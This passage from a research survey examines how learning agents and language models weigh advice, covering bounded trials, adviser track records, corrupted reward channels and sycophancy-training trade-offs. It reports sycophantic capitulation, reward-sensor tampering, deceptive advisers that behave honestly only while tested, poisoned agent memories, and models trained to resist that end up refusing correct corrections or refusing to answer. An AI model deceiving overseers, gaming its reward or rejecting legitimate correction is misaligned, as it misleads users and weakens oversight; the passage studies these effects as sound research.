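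Reasoning still makes a model a better adviser overall. It cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37 to 14 per cent. But Althoubi found no good way to use the models' confidence to identify the remaining errors. He tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right when the model did not reason, but a sign that it was wrong when the model did. A learner that relies on an adviser's stated confidence would therefore have to find out what high confidence means for each model.

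Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding, in which changing the order of the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 50 to 29 per cent. Some of the agreement had come from an option's position in the list. A learner that asks for the same advice again should therefore list the possible actions in a different order.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts. More consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after allowing for their scores on tests of medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model was more prone to mistakes. A designer could therefore use the measure to choose between advisers, but a learner could not use it to judge a particular suggestion.

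All these studies used questions and answers, not advice to a learner in the middle of a task.

### How to find out which mistakes an adviser makes

The experiments with human advisers described so far report at most how often people were right, not whether they were wrong in the same states each time. Researchers could measure this by asking for advice in states where they know the best action, then asking again later with the actions reordered and the first answers hidden. Suppose an adviser gets 40 of 200 states wrong the first time. If the errors are random, the adviser should get about 8 of those 40 wrong again, and if they are patterned, nearly all 40.

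The researchers should choose these states from those that learners visit, including early in training, because an adviser like the cleaning robot's specialist looks excellent when tested on its own route. Comparing copied simulator runs to get g and h would also reveal advice that is right only for the adviser, provided the learner chooses its own actions after following each suggestion.

Deliberate errors are harder to identify. Mistakes may cluster at important decisions because those decisions are also the hardest, so clustering does not prove bad intent. A better test is to randomly vary what the adviser knows about the learner, such as whether the learner is about to check the suggestion. The adviser's error rate should stay about the same if it is honest and change if it adapts to the learner's defences. This test would still miss an adviser that stays honest until the test is over.

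## Whether a learner can judge advice it cannot yet check

Researchers can test an adviser in states where they know the best action, but a learner often gets advice about states it knows nothing about. Suppose the learner at the junction has found only the near exit, and an adviser tells it to take the long corridor on the left. The learner should follow the advice if it is right and ignore it if it is wrong. There is a short argument that no rule can do both.

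### Two worlds that look the same

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Before the learner has tried the advised course, its evidence can be the same whether the advice is right or wrong.
- A rule that uses only that evidence must treat right and wrong advice alike.
- So a filter strict enough to stop unverified bad advice also stops unverified good advice.

To test the claim about evidence, suppose the far exit is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and the adviser says "left" in both. A learner that has only walked to the near exit has seen the same things in both worlds, so it cannot tell whether the tip is right. Ten steps down the left corridor would not help, because the long corridors look identical for 19 steps. But a learner that had already reached the wall on the left could reject the tip, and if the wall were visible from the entrance, one step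 would be enough to check it. On BabyAI, Shihab and colleagues' certificate let through more right answers than wrong ones, so that learner must have had some relevant experience.

The claim about rules is almost a matter of logic, since the same evidence always leads to the same decision. A learner that chooses at random, following the tip with probability f, follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, so if it ignores 95 per cent of wrong tips, it also ignores 95 per cent of right ones. On a single run, it loses an average of 3.33 × (1 − f) when the tip is right and 4.85 × f when it is wrong, compared with the better of following the tip and taking the near exit. It can reduce one loss only by increasing the other. The larger of the two is smallest at f = 0.41, where both are 1.97.

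The learner cannot pick out the good tips about actions it has not tried, but it can still follow all of them if the adviser meets the break-even reliability, and none otherwise. The execution certificate is cautious and rejects most of this advice.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, calculated how much a learner risks by favouring a familiar option. The learner chooses repeatedly between options whose rewards vary by chance, and sees only the reward of the option it takes. Its regret is the reward it loses, on average, compared with always taking the best option. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the worst regret when the first option is best, multiplied by the worst regret when the second is best, must be at least 10,000, leaving out constant factors. A learner that treats the options equally can keep both figures near 100. If it favours the familiar option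 enough to keep its regret at 10 when that option is best, it risks losing 1,000 when the other is better. If it keeps that regret at 1, it risks losing 10,000, as much as if it never tried the other option.

This loss arises because the learner cannot see what it would have earned from the other options. If it saw every option's reward after each round, it could favour one and lose little by doing so. The result also depends on chance variation, which the corridors lack. Nothing in them changes from run to run, so one visit to the end of the left corridor is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

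### A bounded trial

The learner can decide how much reward it is willing to risk, follow the tip once, and then keep or drop it. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the value of advice in a situation that keeps recurring. If the advice succeeds with probability η, reduces the learner's shortfall from g to ε, and gets used m times, it is worth at least

ηm(g − ε) − c

where c is its cost. Suppose the learner has 50 runs left and thinks the tip has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The near exit falls short of the far one by 3.33, and a correct tip removes the whole shortfall, so g = 3.33 and ε = 0. A wrong tip wastes one run worth 4.85, which happens 80 per cent of the time, so c is 3.88. The trial is worth 0.2 × 50 × 3.33 − 3.88, or about 29. With only one run left, the same trial is worth −3.2.

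Turning back early would make the trial cheaper but useless, since only the end of the corridor differs between the two worlds.

It is harder to decide when to give up on a tip if a correct tip can fail by chance. Suppose the far exit, if it exists, is open on only 80 per cent of runs, and a closed exit looks like a wall. The far corridor then yields 6.54 on average, still more than the near exit. A learner that gives up after one failure abandons a correct tip 20 per cent of the time. One that gives up after three failures abandons fewer than 1 per cent of correct tips, but wastes three runs on a wrong one. With 50 runs left and a 20 per cent chance that the tip is right, the one-failure rule gains about 9.7 on average and the three-failure rule about 5, so the rule that gains more also discards more good advice.

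Trying a tip is still dangerous where the corridor may end in a pit. An adviser can also exploit trials by offering a new false tip after each failure. With 50 runs left, a tip is worth trying if it has a 3 per cent chance of being right, so a learner that judged each tip separately would try nearly all of them. To avoid this, the learner has to trust new tips less after earlier ones fail.

### The adviser's record in similar states

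An adviser's good record can make a tip believable before the learner has tried it. Suppose the learner has fully explored three other junctions and asks the adviser about each. If it starts with no opinion of the adviser and all three answers are right, the standard estimate of the adviser's reliability is 80 per cent, which is above the 59 per cent needed to follow the new tip on a single run. If only two answers are right, the estimate is 60 per cent, which is barely enough.

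*Peer Learning* (2023) tested two ways of judging advice among agents that learn together and suggest actions to one another. In one, a critic estimates the value of the suggested action, regardless of who suggested it. In the other, the agent keeps a trust value for each peer, based on how good that peer's past advice was. The critic has little data for its estimate when the agent has never tried the action, but a trust value can still distinguish good advisers from bad ones. The agents did better when they compared the advice with the action they would have taken alone, because peers then got no credit for suggestions that were no better than that action.

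A single trust value hides differences in an adviser's reliability between states. Yamagata and colleagues estimate feedback consistency for each state and action, but then average the estimates, which hides the same differences. In a simulated task where the adviser's reliability varied between states, Shihab and colleagues used a model that predicted the adviser's answers from features of each state. The model settled 8.8 of the 12 decisions that the learner could ask about, against 5.6 for simpler predictors, including one that treated every state separately. An adviser's record also goes out of date when its reliability changes, and Asmar and Kochenderfer designed their estimate to follow such changes.

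The difficulty is deciding which states are similar. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learner trains a network to copy the adviser's answers, then reuses the copied answers in states that the network rates as familiar enough. With a looser threshold, the learner can reuse more advice, but more of it will be wrong. A learner that extends its trust in an adviser from states it can check to similar states it can't check faces the same trade-off. The states it can check are those it already knows, which may also be the easier ones.

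Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject can reasonably choose between rival experts. In two of his examples, a listener judges whether a speaker was in a position to know. A juror who did not see the crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and test the witness's eyesight. A listener with closed eyes believes a stranger's description of passing cars, then looks up and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

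A learner could do something similar if its adviser is a program that logs the states it has visited. The cleaning robot's short-route specialist had an excellent record, but its log would have shown no visits to some of the states where beginners needed help. However, a learner cannot use a log to detect a lie, and a language model has no comparable log.

### Agreement and reasons

Consulting several advisers can help even if the learner has no experience of the corridors. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of two long corridors, left or right, has an exit, and each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. If three advisers independently say "left", the odds in favour of the left are 4 × 4 × 4 to one, a probability of about 98 per cent. If all three copied the same map, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

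The learner can look for such shared errors in states it has already explored. Two independent advisers who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time should both be wrong in about 4 per cent of those states. If they are both wrong in close to 20 per cent, the second adviser adds almost nothing. But this check does not show whether they also share a mistake about the left corridor.

An adviser can also give a reason that the learner can partly test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser has explored the long corridors, and otherwise it is guessing. The tip is then right 55 per cent of the time, so on a single run the learner should take the near exit. The adviser then adds that there is a scratch on the wall one step inside. An adviser who has been there would get this right 95 per cent of the time, and a guesser 10 per cent. If the learner steps in and sees the scratch, the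 chance that the adviser has been there rises to 51 per cent and the chance that the tip is right rises to 76 per cent, so the learner should continue. If there is no scratch, it steps back and loses 0.10. On average, checking for the scratch gains the learner 0.17 per run.

Both corridors have the scratch, so an adviser's correct description of it gives no direct clue to where the exit is. It is evidence that the adviser knows the place. A correct description of grey walls would not be useful evidence, because anyone could guess them. A dishonest adviser who has explored the corridors can describe the scratch correctly and lie about the exit, so a correct detail is stronger evidence of the adviser's knowledge than of its honesty.

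Shihab and colleagues distinguish advice that only suggests an action from advice that is also evidence about the learner's surroundings. They compared the two uses on a small simulated task where they knew how likely each answer was in each possible world. A learner that never asked for advice scored 0.457, one that used answers only as suggestions scored 0.566, and one that also used them to update its beliefs scored 0.620, although the margins of error of the last two overlapped. They did not try belief updating with real language models, because those probabilities are unknown.

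### When the reward is wrong

Trials of advice and records of past advice both use reward to judge which advice was right. In Krening and Feigh's rescue game, the reward slightly favours the route past the radiation leak, so both methods would count against a sound warning about the leak.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study learners whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, no learner can reliably do well. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the learner observes the same rewards in both. A policy that collects 70 of a possible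 100 in one world collects 30 in the other. In the worst case, any learner's regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof has the same structure as the two corridors, but here the learner cannot verify the reward even after trying the action.

Limiting the corruption does not guarantee that a learner does well. Everitt and colleagues also consider environments without traps, where the learner can stay in any state, many states have a high reward and only a couple have false readings. Even there, a learner that treats readings as evidence about the true reward, instead of simply maximising them, can settle permanently in a state with a false reading. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 in reward per step.

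An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings, and the learner reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the learner could get a report on both states from each of them, and both reports gave 0 and 1, those would have to be the true rewards, since at most one state gives false readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find the true rewards if it gets reports on every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, the correct reports always form a majority.

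Advice can provide such reports, because an adviser can describe a corridor that the learner is not in. Everitt and colleagues compare several sources:

| Source | What the learner can find out | Protection against sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The reward of the current state | Only if no readings are false |
| Watching a person act | The relative value of states that are a few steps away | Partial, because few places give evidence about each state |
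| Stories | The value of any state that a story can describe | Good, if the learner can hear stories in many places |
| Careful human evaluations | The value of any state the person evaluates | Good, if the learner receives them where its sensors are known to work |

In the rescue game, someone could compare the two routes while the learner was back in the laboratory, and the learner could give that judgement more weight than the two extra points. But the proof assumes that errors depend on where the learner is when it receives a report. An evaluator who misunderstands radiation would give the same wrong answer wherever the learner was, so taking the majority of such reports would not correct the error.

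When better data is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the learner picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and the learner can stay in any state it chooses, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, so it would do little for a learner choosing between two exits.

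### Advice the learner has no concept for

A learner can also reject good advice because the learner does not represent what the advice is about. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, which also brings the cup closer to the table. If the robot's model does not include distance from people, the robot wrongly learns to stay near the table.

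To avoid this, the robot estimates how well its model explains the push. It works out the smallest push u* that would have had the same effect on the things it does represent, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints, seven, and ‖u‖² measures the person's effort. If the effort was 10 and the smallest sufficient effort was 9.5, β is 7, and the push looks like a deliberate attempt to change something the robot knows about. If an effort of 3 would have been enough, β is 0.5. The robot then assumes the person was probably correcting something else and learns little or nothing from the push.

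In a study with 12 participants, when people were correcting something that the robot's model lacked, this robot stayed significantly closer to the desired movement than one that learned from every push. When the model included the feature, the two robots did not differ significantly. Ignoring pushes that its model could not explain therefore protected the robot without noticeably slowing its learning from the others. But it still did not learn what the participants wanted when its model lacked the feature.

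A learner that judges advisers by how confidently it can interpret them can penalise good advice. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot could represent only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person demonstrated, slightly clumsily, how to keep a cup near the table, the robot identified the right goal with moderately high confidence. After a flawless simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body, a goal it could not represent, it gave every goal roughly equal probability and had the lowest possible confidence in all of them. A learner that used this confidence to judge advisers would trust the clumsy one more.

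Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could discard such input or stop and ask for clarification. Discarding it leaves the robot carrying cups too close to people. If the robot asks, the person can name what is missing, but the robot must then be able to add it to its model. The 2018 paper notes that one correction is usually too little data for that. A robot with a richer set of concepts may instead find some explanation for almost any input, and so treat a sign of a missing concept as slight clumsiness. It would need much more input to discover that no single explanation fits all of it.

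In the rescue game, a learner that cannot sense radiation would have the same problem with the warnings. When advice it cannot explain keeps recurring in one place, the learner has reason to ask about it, since the cause could be either a concept it lacks or a systematic error in the advice.

### An experiment with matched worlds

Researchers could compare these remedies by building pairs of worlds like those with the far exit on the left and on the right. The adviser would give the same tip in both worlds, and the learner would observe the same things until it tried the advised corridor or used another source of evidence. Without such a source, the learner should follow right and wrong tips equally often. If it did not, the worlds would contain an unintended clue.

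The researchers would then add one source of evidence at a time, first in a setting where it should help and then in one where it should not:

| Source of evidence | Should help | Should not help |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded trial | Many runs left | One run left |
| Record in similar states | The adviser is equally reliable at known and unknown junctions | The adviser is wrong only at unknown junctions |
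| Agreement | Each adviser explored the corridors separately | All the advisers use the same faulty map |
| Testable reason | Only honest advisers have explored the corridors | Dishonest advisers have explored them too |

For each setting, researchers should report the share of right tips followed, the share of wrong tips followed, and the reward left after subtracting what the learner lost gathering evidence. One combined score could not distinguish a learner that judges well from one that rejects everything. Shihab and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, but their learner had already practised in the environment, so it did not have matched evidence about right and wrong answers. Distinguishing a 60 per cent rate of following tips from a 50 per cent rate would take nearly 400 learners in each world, which is practical for tasks as small as the corridors.

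Two more variations would test the remedies against the harder problems. In one, the far exit would falsely read zero. A learner that relies on trials and records should then reject correct tips, while one that relies on agreement among well-informed advisers should still favour them. In the other, the near exit would lead past a hazard that the learner cannot sense, and only a learner that can ask what a warning means should be able to use it.

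## Whether language models taught to resist wrong advice still accept right advice

A language model that answers questions usually cannot test advice the way a learner at the junction can, by walking to the end of a corridor. When a user or another model disputes its answer, it has to keep or change the answer using only what it learned in training, and it receives no reward either way. What it learned can still help it judge the advice, because a model that answered wrongly may recognise the right answer when someone names it. A language model could therefore accept more right advice than wrong, whereas a learner facing an unexplored corridor has to treat right and wrong tips alike.

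### Giving up right answers and keeping wrong ones

A model given advice can err by giving up a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has mostly measured how often models give up right answers.

The figures in the next table are invented. Each model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. An adviser then disputes every answer, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when the model was wrong.

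| Invented model | Right answers given up (of 100) | Wrong answers kept (of 100) | Right answers at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable | 60 | 10 | 130 |
| Stubborn | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Discerning | 20 | 25 | 155 |

Ranking models only by how few right answers they give up would put the stubborn model first, even though it finishes with the fewest right answers. The pliable model would come first if the ranking counted only wrong answers kept.

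A test that counts every changed answer as a fault also penalises models for accepting right advice. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a 2025 test that challenges models on mathematical and medical questions, includes changes from wrong to right in its overall rate. *PARROT* (2025) gives that rate as about 58 per cent and notes that most of the changes were towards the right answer.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for combining the two errors. If a share a of the first answers is right, and the model then gives up a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

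(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k), which is 79 per cent for the discerning model and 60 per cent for the pliable one. If the invented models had started with 180 right answers instead of 100, the challenges would have reduced that number to 172 for the stubborn model, 159 for the discerning one and 90 for the pliable one. Stubbornness is therefore a reasonable policy for a model whose first answers are nearly always right.

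### Training on resistance alone

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both errors at once. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, works as follows:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, to appeal to emotion, to resist or to accept. The alternatives form a branching tree of conversations.
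2. Each reply scores a point if its answer is right, plus all the points scored by the replies that follow from it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to right answers later.
3. Where two alternative replies to the same message give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply in a training pair. Some pairs favour resisting a wrong argument and others favour accepting a right one.
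4. The researchers use equal numbers of both kinds and train a model to prefer the better reply in each pair.

For comparison, they also trained models only on the resistance pairs or only on the acceptance pairs. In half of the test conversations, the model began with the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model began with a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes for Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters.

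| Training | Kept the right answer | Adopted the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

A model that switched to the other speaker's answer equally often whether that answer was right or wrong would average 50. The untrained model was therefore only slightly better than one that could not tell good advice from bad.

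Resistance training nearly eliminated the largest model's ability to accept corrections and did not make it better at keeping right answers. Results varied widely between runs, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. In the two smaller models, resistance training improved resistance, but acceptance fell from 59 to 19 per cent in one and from 66 to 22 per cent in the other. Balanced training improved the average for all three models, although one of the smaller ones accepted slightly fewer corrections than before.

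A test that used only wrong advice would have hidden most of this. When an adversary argued for false claims, the resistance-only 70B model adopted 15 per cent of them, the balanced model 23 per cent and the untrained model 61 per cent, so resistance-only training was the best method by that measure.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied how a balanced model decides whether to change its answer. They could correctly predict its decision in 96 per cent of cases, and the only significant factors were how probable the model itself found its current answer and the proposed one. It had learned to compare the two and take the more plausible, much as the execution certificate compares an advised action with the alternatives. Such a model can accept a right answer only if it already finds that answer plausible, and a plausible wrong answer could still mislead it.

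### The same trade-off in newer models

These models date from 2024, but later work has found similar trade-offs. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested pressure and evidence separately. When a model's first answer was right, a user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. The four open models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave up on average between 17 and 74 per cent of their right answers and corrected between 54 and 64 per cent of their wrong ones.

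The researchers then trained the models to withstand pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving up right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of using the notes to correct wrong answers fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made the model give up right answers 41.9 points less often and correct wrong ones 9.6 points more often, so training a model to resist pressure does not always make it worse at accepting corrections. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, gave up more right answers on all four datasets afterward.

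Training on both abilities together helped, but it did not improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. To guard against the same problem, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used two training prompts for each question, one from a user with a wrong opinion and one from a user with the right opinion, so that a model could not do well by always disagreeing.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that training against pressure can make a model ignore good evidence, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell good evidence from bad.

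Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted claims from users and claims from sources that the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. Of the two frontier models from Anthropic in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of users' claims and 98 per cent of those from reliable sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 per cent respectively. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy, but it also ignored most claims from reliable sources.

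Half of the claims were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 accepted an average of 27 per cent of claims from reliable sources, so it can have accepted at most about 54 per cent of the right ones. Sonnet 5 accepted an average of 98 per cent, so it must have accepted at least about 96 per cent of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable to believe a reliable source that turns out to be wrong, since the model can judge only by the support available at the time. But the prompt may describe a source falsely, and a model that accepts nearly everything from a source labelled as reliable depends completely on the label.

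Both kinds of acceptance also fell when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy. Instructions that mentioned only users also made models less willing to believe other sources. In two smaller open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models deferred less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that the same parts of the network support both behaviours, at least in models of that size.

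### When the challenge contains no information

An objection such as "Are you sure?" gives a model no argument to evaluate, so the model can improve its answer only by reconsidering it on its own. *Certainty robustness* (2026) replied "You are wrong!" to three models' answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave up 14 of its 169 right answers, GPT-5.2 gave up 30 of 133, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 of 131. Each model corrected 11 wrong answers, even though Sonnet 4.5 was much more willing to change its answers.

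*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar imbalance in one Qwen and one Llama model. Under pushback, the models gave up 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of their wrong ones. Some imbalance is natural, since a model that changes a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

Lee's results suggest that the effect of challenging a model depends on how much it can write before it answers again. He challenged four open models on multiple-choice questions. With replies limited to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The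 questions had four options, so replacing every wrong answer at random would have corrected about 33 per cent. Qwen3-4B must therefore have used knowledge that it had not used in its first answers.

However, the models gave their first answers without reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from the chance to reason, not the challenge. Some questions may also leave little to reason about. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, found that empty challenges made models give up right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

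Lee also adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to try to stop it from giving up right answers, in a test where the model answered without reasoning. At one setting, it never gave up a right answer, but its correction rate fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent and its accuracy did not change.

The strongest recent models can usually resist a student who insists that a correct solution is wrong. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models problems about the forces in frameworks of bars, and a simulated student then presented a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong. On problems that they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6 to 50 per cent of cases. They also found 90.4 to 100 per cent of the errors that the researchers had put into other solutions, but there the student only asked whether the work was correct. The experiment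 therefore did not test whether a model that resists a mistaken student would also resist one who defended flawed work, or whether it would accept a correction to its own answer.

### How much weight opposing advice gets

A model that knows how reliable its adviser is can calculate how much to change its confidence in an answer. If a question has two options and the model and adviser make errors independently, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, so the model should keep its answer, with 63 per cent confidence.

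Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this ideal. Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers then showed it an answer that they had chosen but attributed to a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. When this advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 85.0 per cent of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2 per cent of the time if it could see that answer.

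With its first answer hidden, Gemma gave far too much weight to the advice:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an ideal model switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was less than 77 per cent sure of its answer to a question with two options, it usually gave in to an adviser who was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while advice that agreed with Gemma had about the right effect.

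Showing Gemma the first answer did not correct this. It made the model more confident in that answer, and even after the researchers accounted for the extra confidence, opposing advice still moved the model 2.0 times as far as it should have. These two biases have opposite effects, so a model can look too resistant to advice or too easily swayed by it, depending on what the prompt includes.

The researchers also presented Gemma with a wrong answer as if it were the model's own, on the trivial task of saying which of two numbers is even. Gemma changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time. In some of the cases where it kept the wrong answer, the adviser had endorsed that answer too. The main experiment did not separate changes towards the right answer from changes away from it, so it shows how strongly advice influences a model's answers but not how well the model chooses between them.

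### Wrong lessons in an agent's memory

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often keep records of earlier tasks and read them before starting a new one. A wrong record is a patterned error, because the agent gets the same bad advice each time it retrieves the record. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how errors spread when an agent follows a flawed example, stores the resulting run as a new example, and later copies that one too. The researchers tested several ways of choosing which runs to store in AgentDriver, a driving agent. Each did worse than the same method with corrected runs, and the gap appeared immediately.

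Reward does not always stop this. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study by Asadolahi and colleagues in which agents scored their own runs, rated wrong ones too highly and then reused them. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues on adversaries who supply experiences that are correct in their own setting, which the agent turns into rules that are too general. Each experience would pass a check, but applying it elsewhere causes harm.

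There is some evidence that agents recover from mistakes within a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, and 20.6 per cent of those in which they recovered from none. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent of errors of a different type. However, these were the agents' own errors rather than wrong advice, and agents may both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks.

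*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes a safeguard that does not require the agent to distrust its whole memory. When the agent stores a run, it also records which later observation showed whether a decision was right or wrong. Each lesson includes the conditions under which it does and does not apply.

### What carries over to learners that receive reward

In the question-answering experiments, the models received no reward after accepting or rejecting advice. Any training took place beforehand, on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The results still matter for designing reinforcement learners because they show the harm one-sided practice can do. Watkins and colleagues' learner practised with a coach who was always right and did badly when the coach made mistakes. A learner that practised only with bad advisers might well ignore good ones, as the resistance-only models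 did.

The experiments do not show whether reward would correct that fault. Reward probably corrects gullibility better than stubbornness, for the same reason that experience corrects false recommendations more easily than false warnings.

Accuracy scores also don't measure how much harm each error does. They count giving up a right answer and rejecting a correction equally. A model that accepts 80 per cent of right advice and 20 per cent of wrong advice might be excellent at trivia but dangerous if it controlled a robot.

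The reward used in training can also favour wrong advice. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of a human judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Of the cases the reward models had got right without the suggestion, they got between 12 and 87 per cent wrong with it, depending on the model and the questions. A language model trained on such scores could receive a high reward for following a user's wrong advice.
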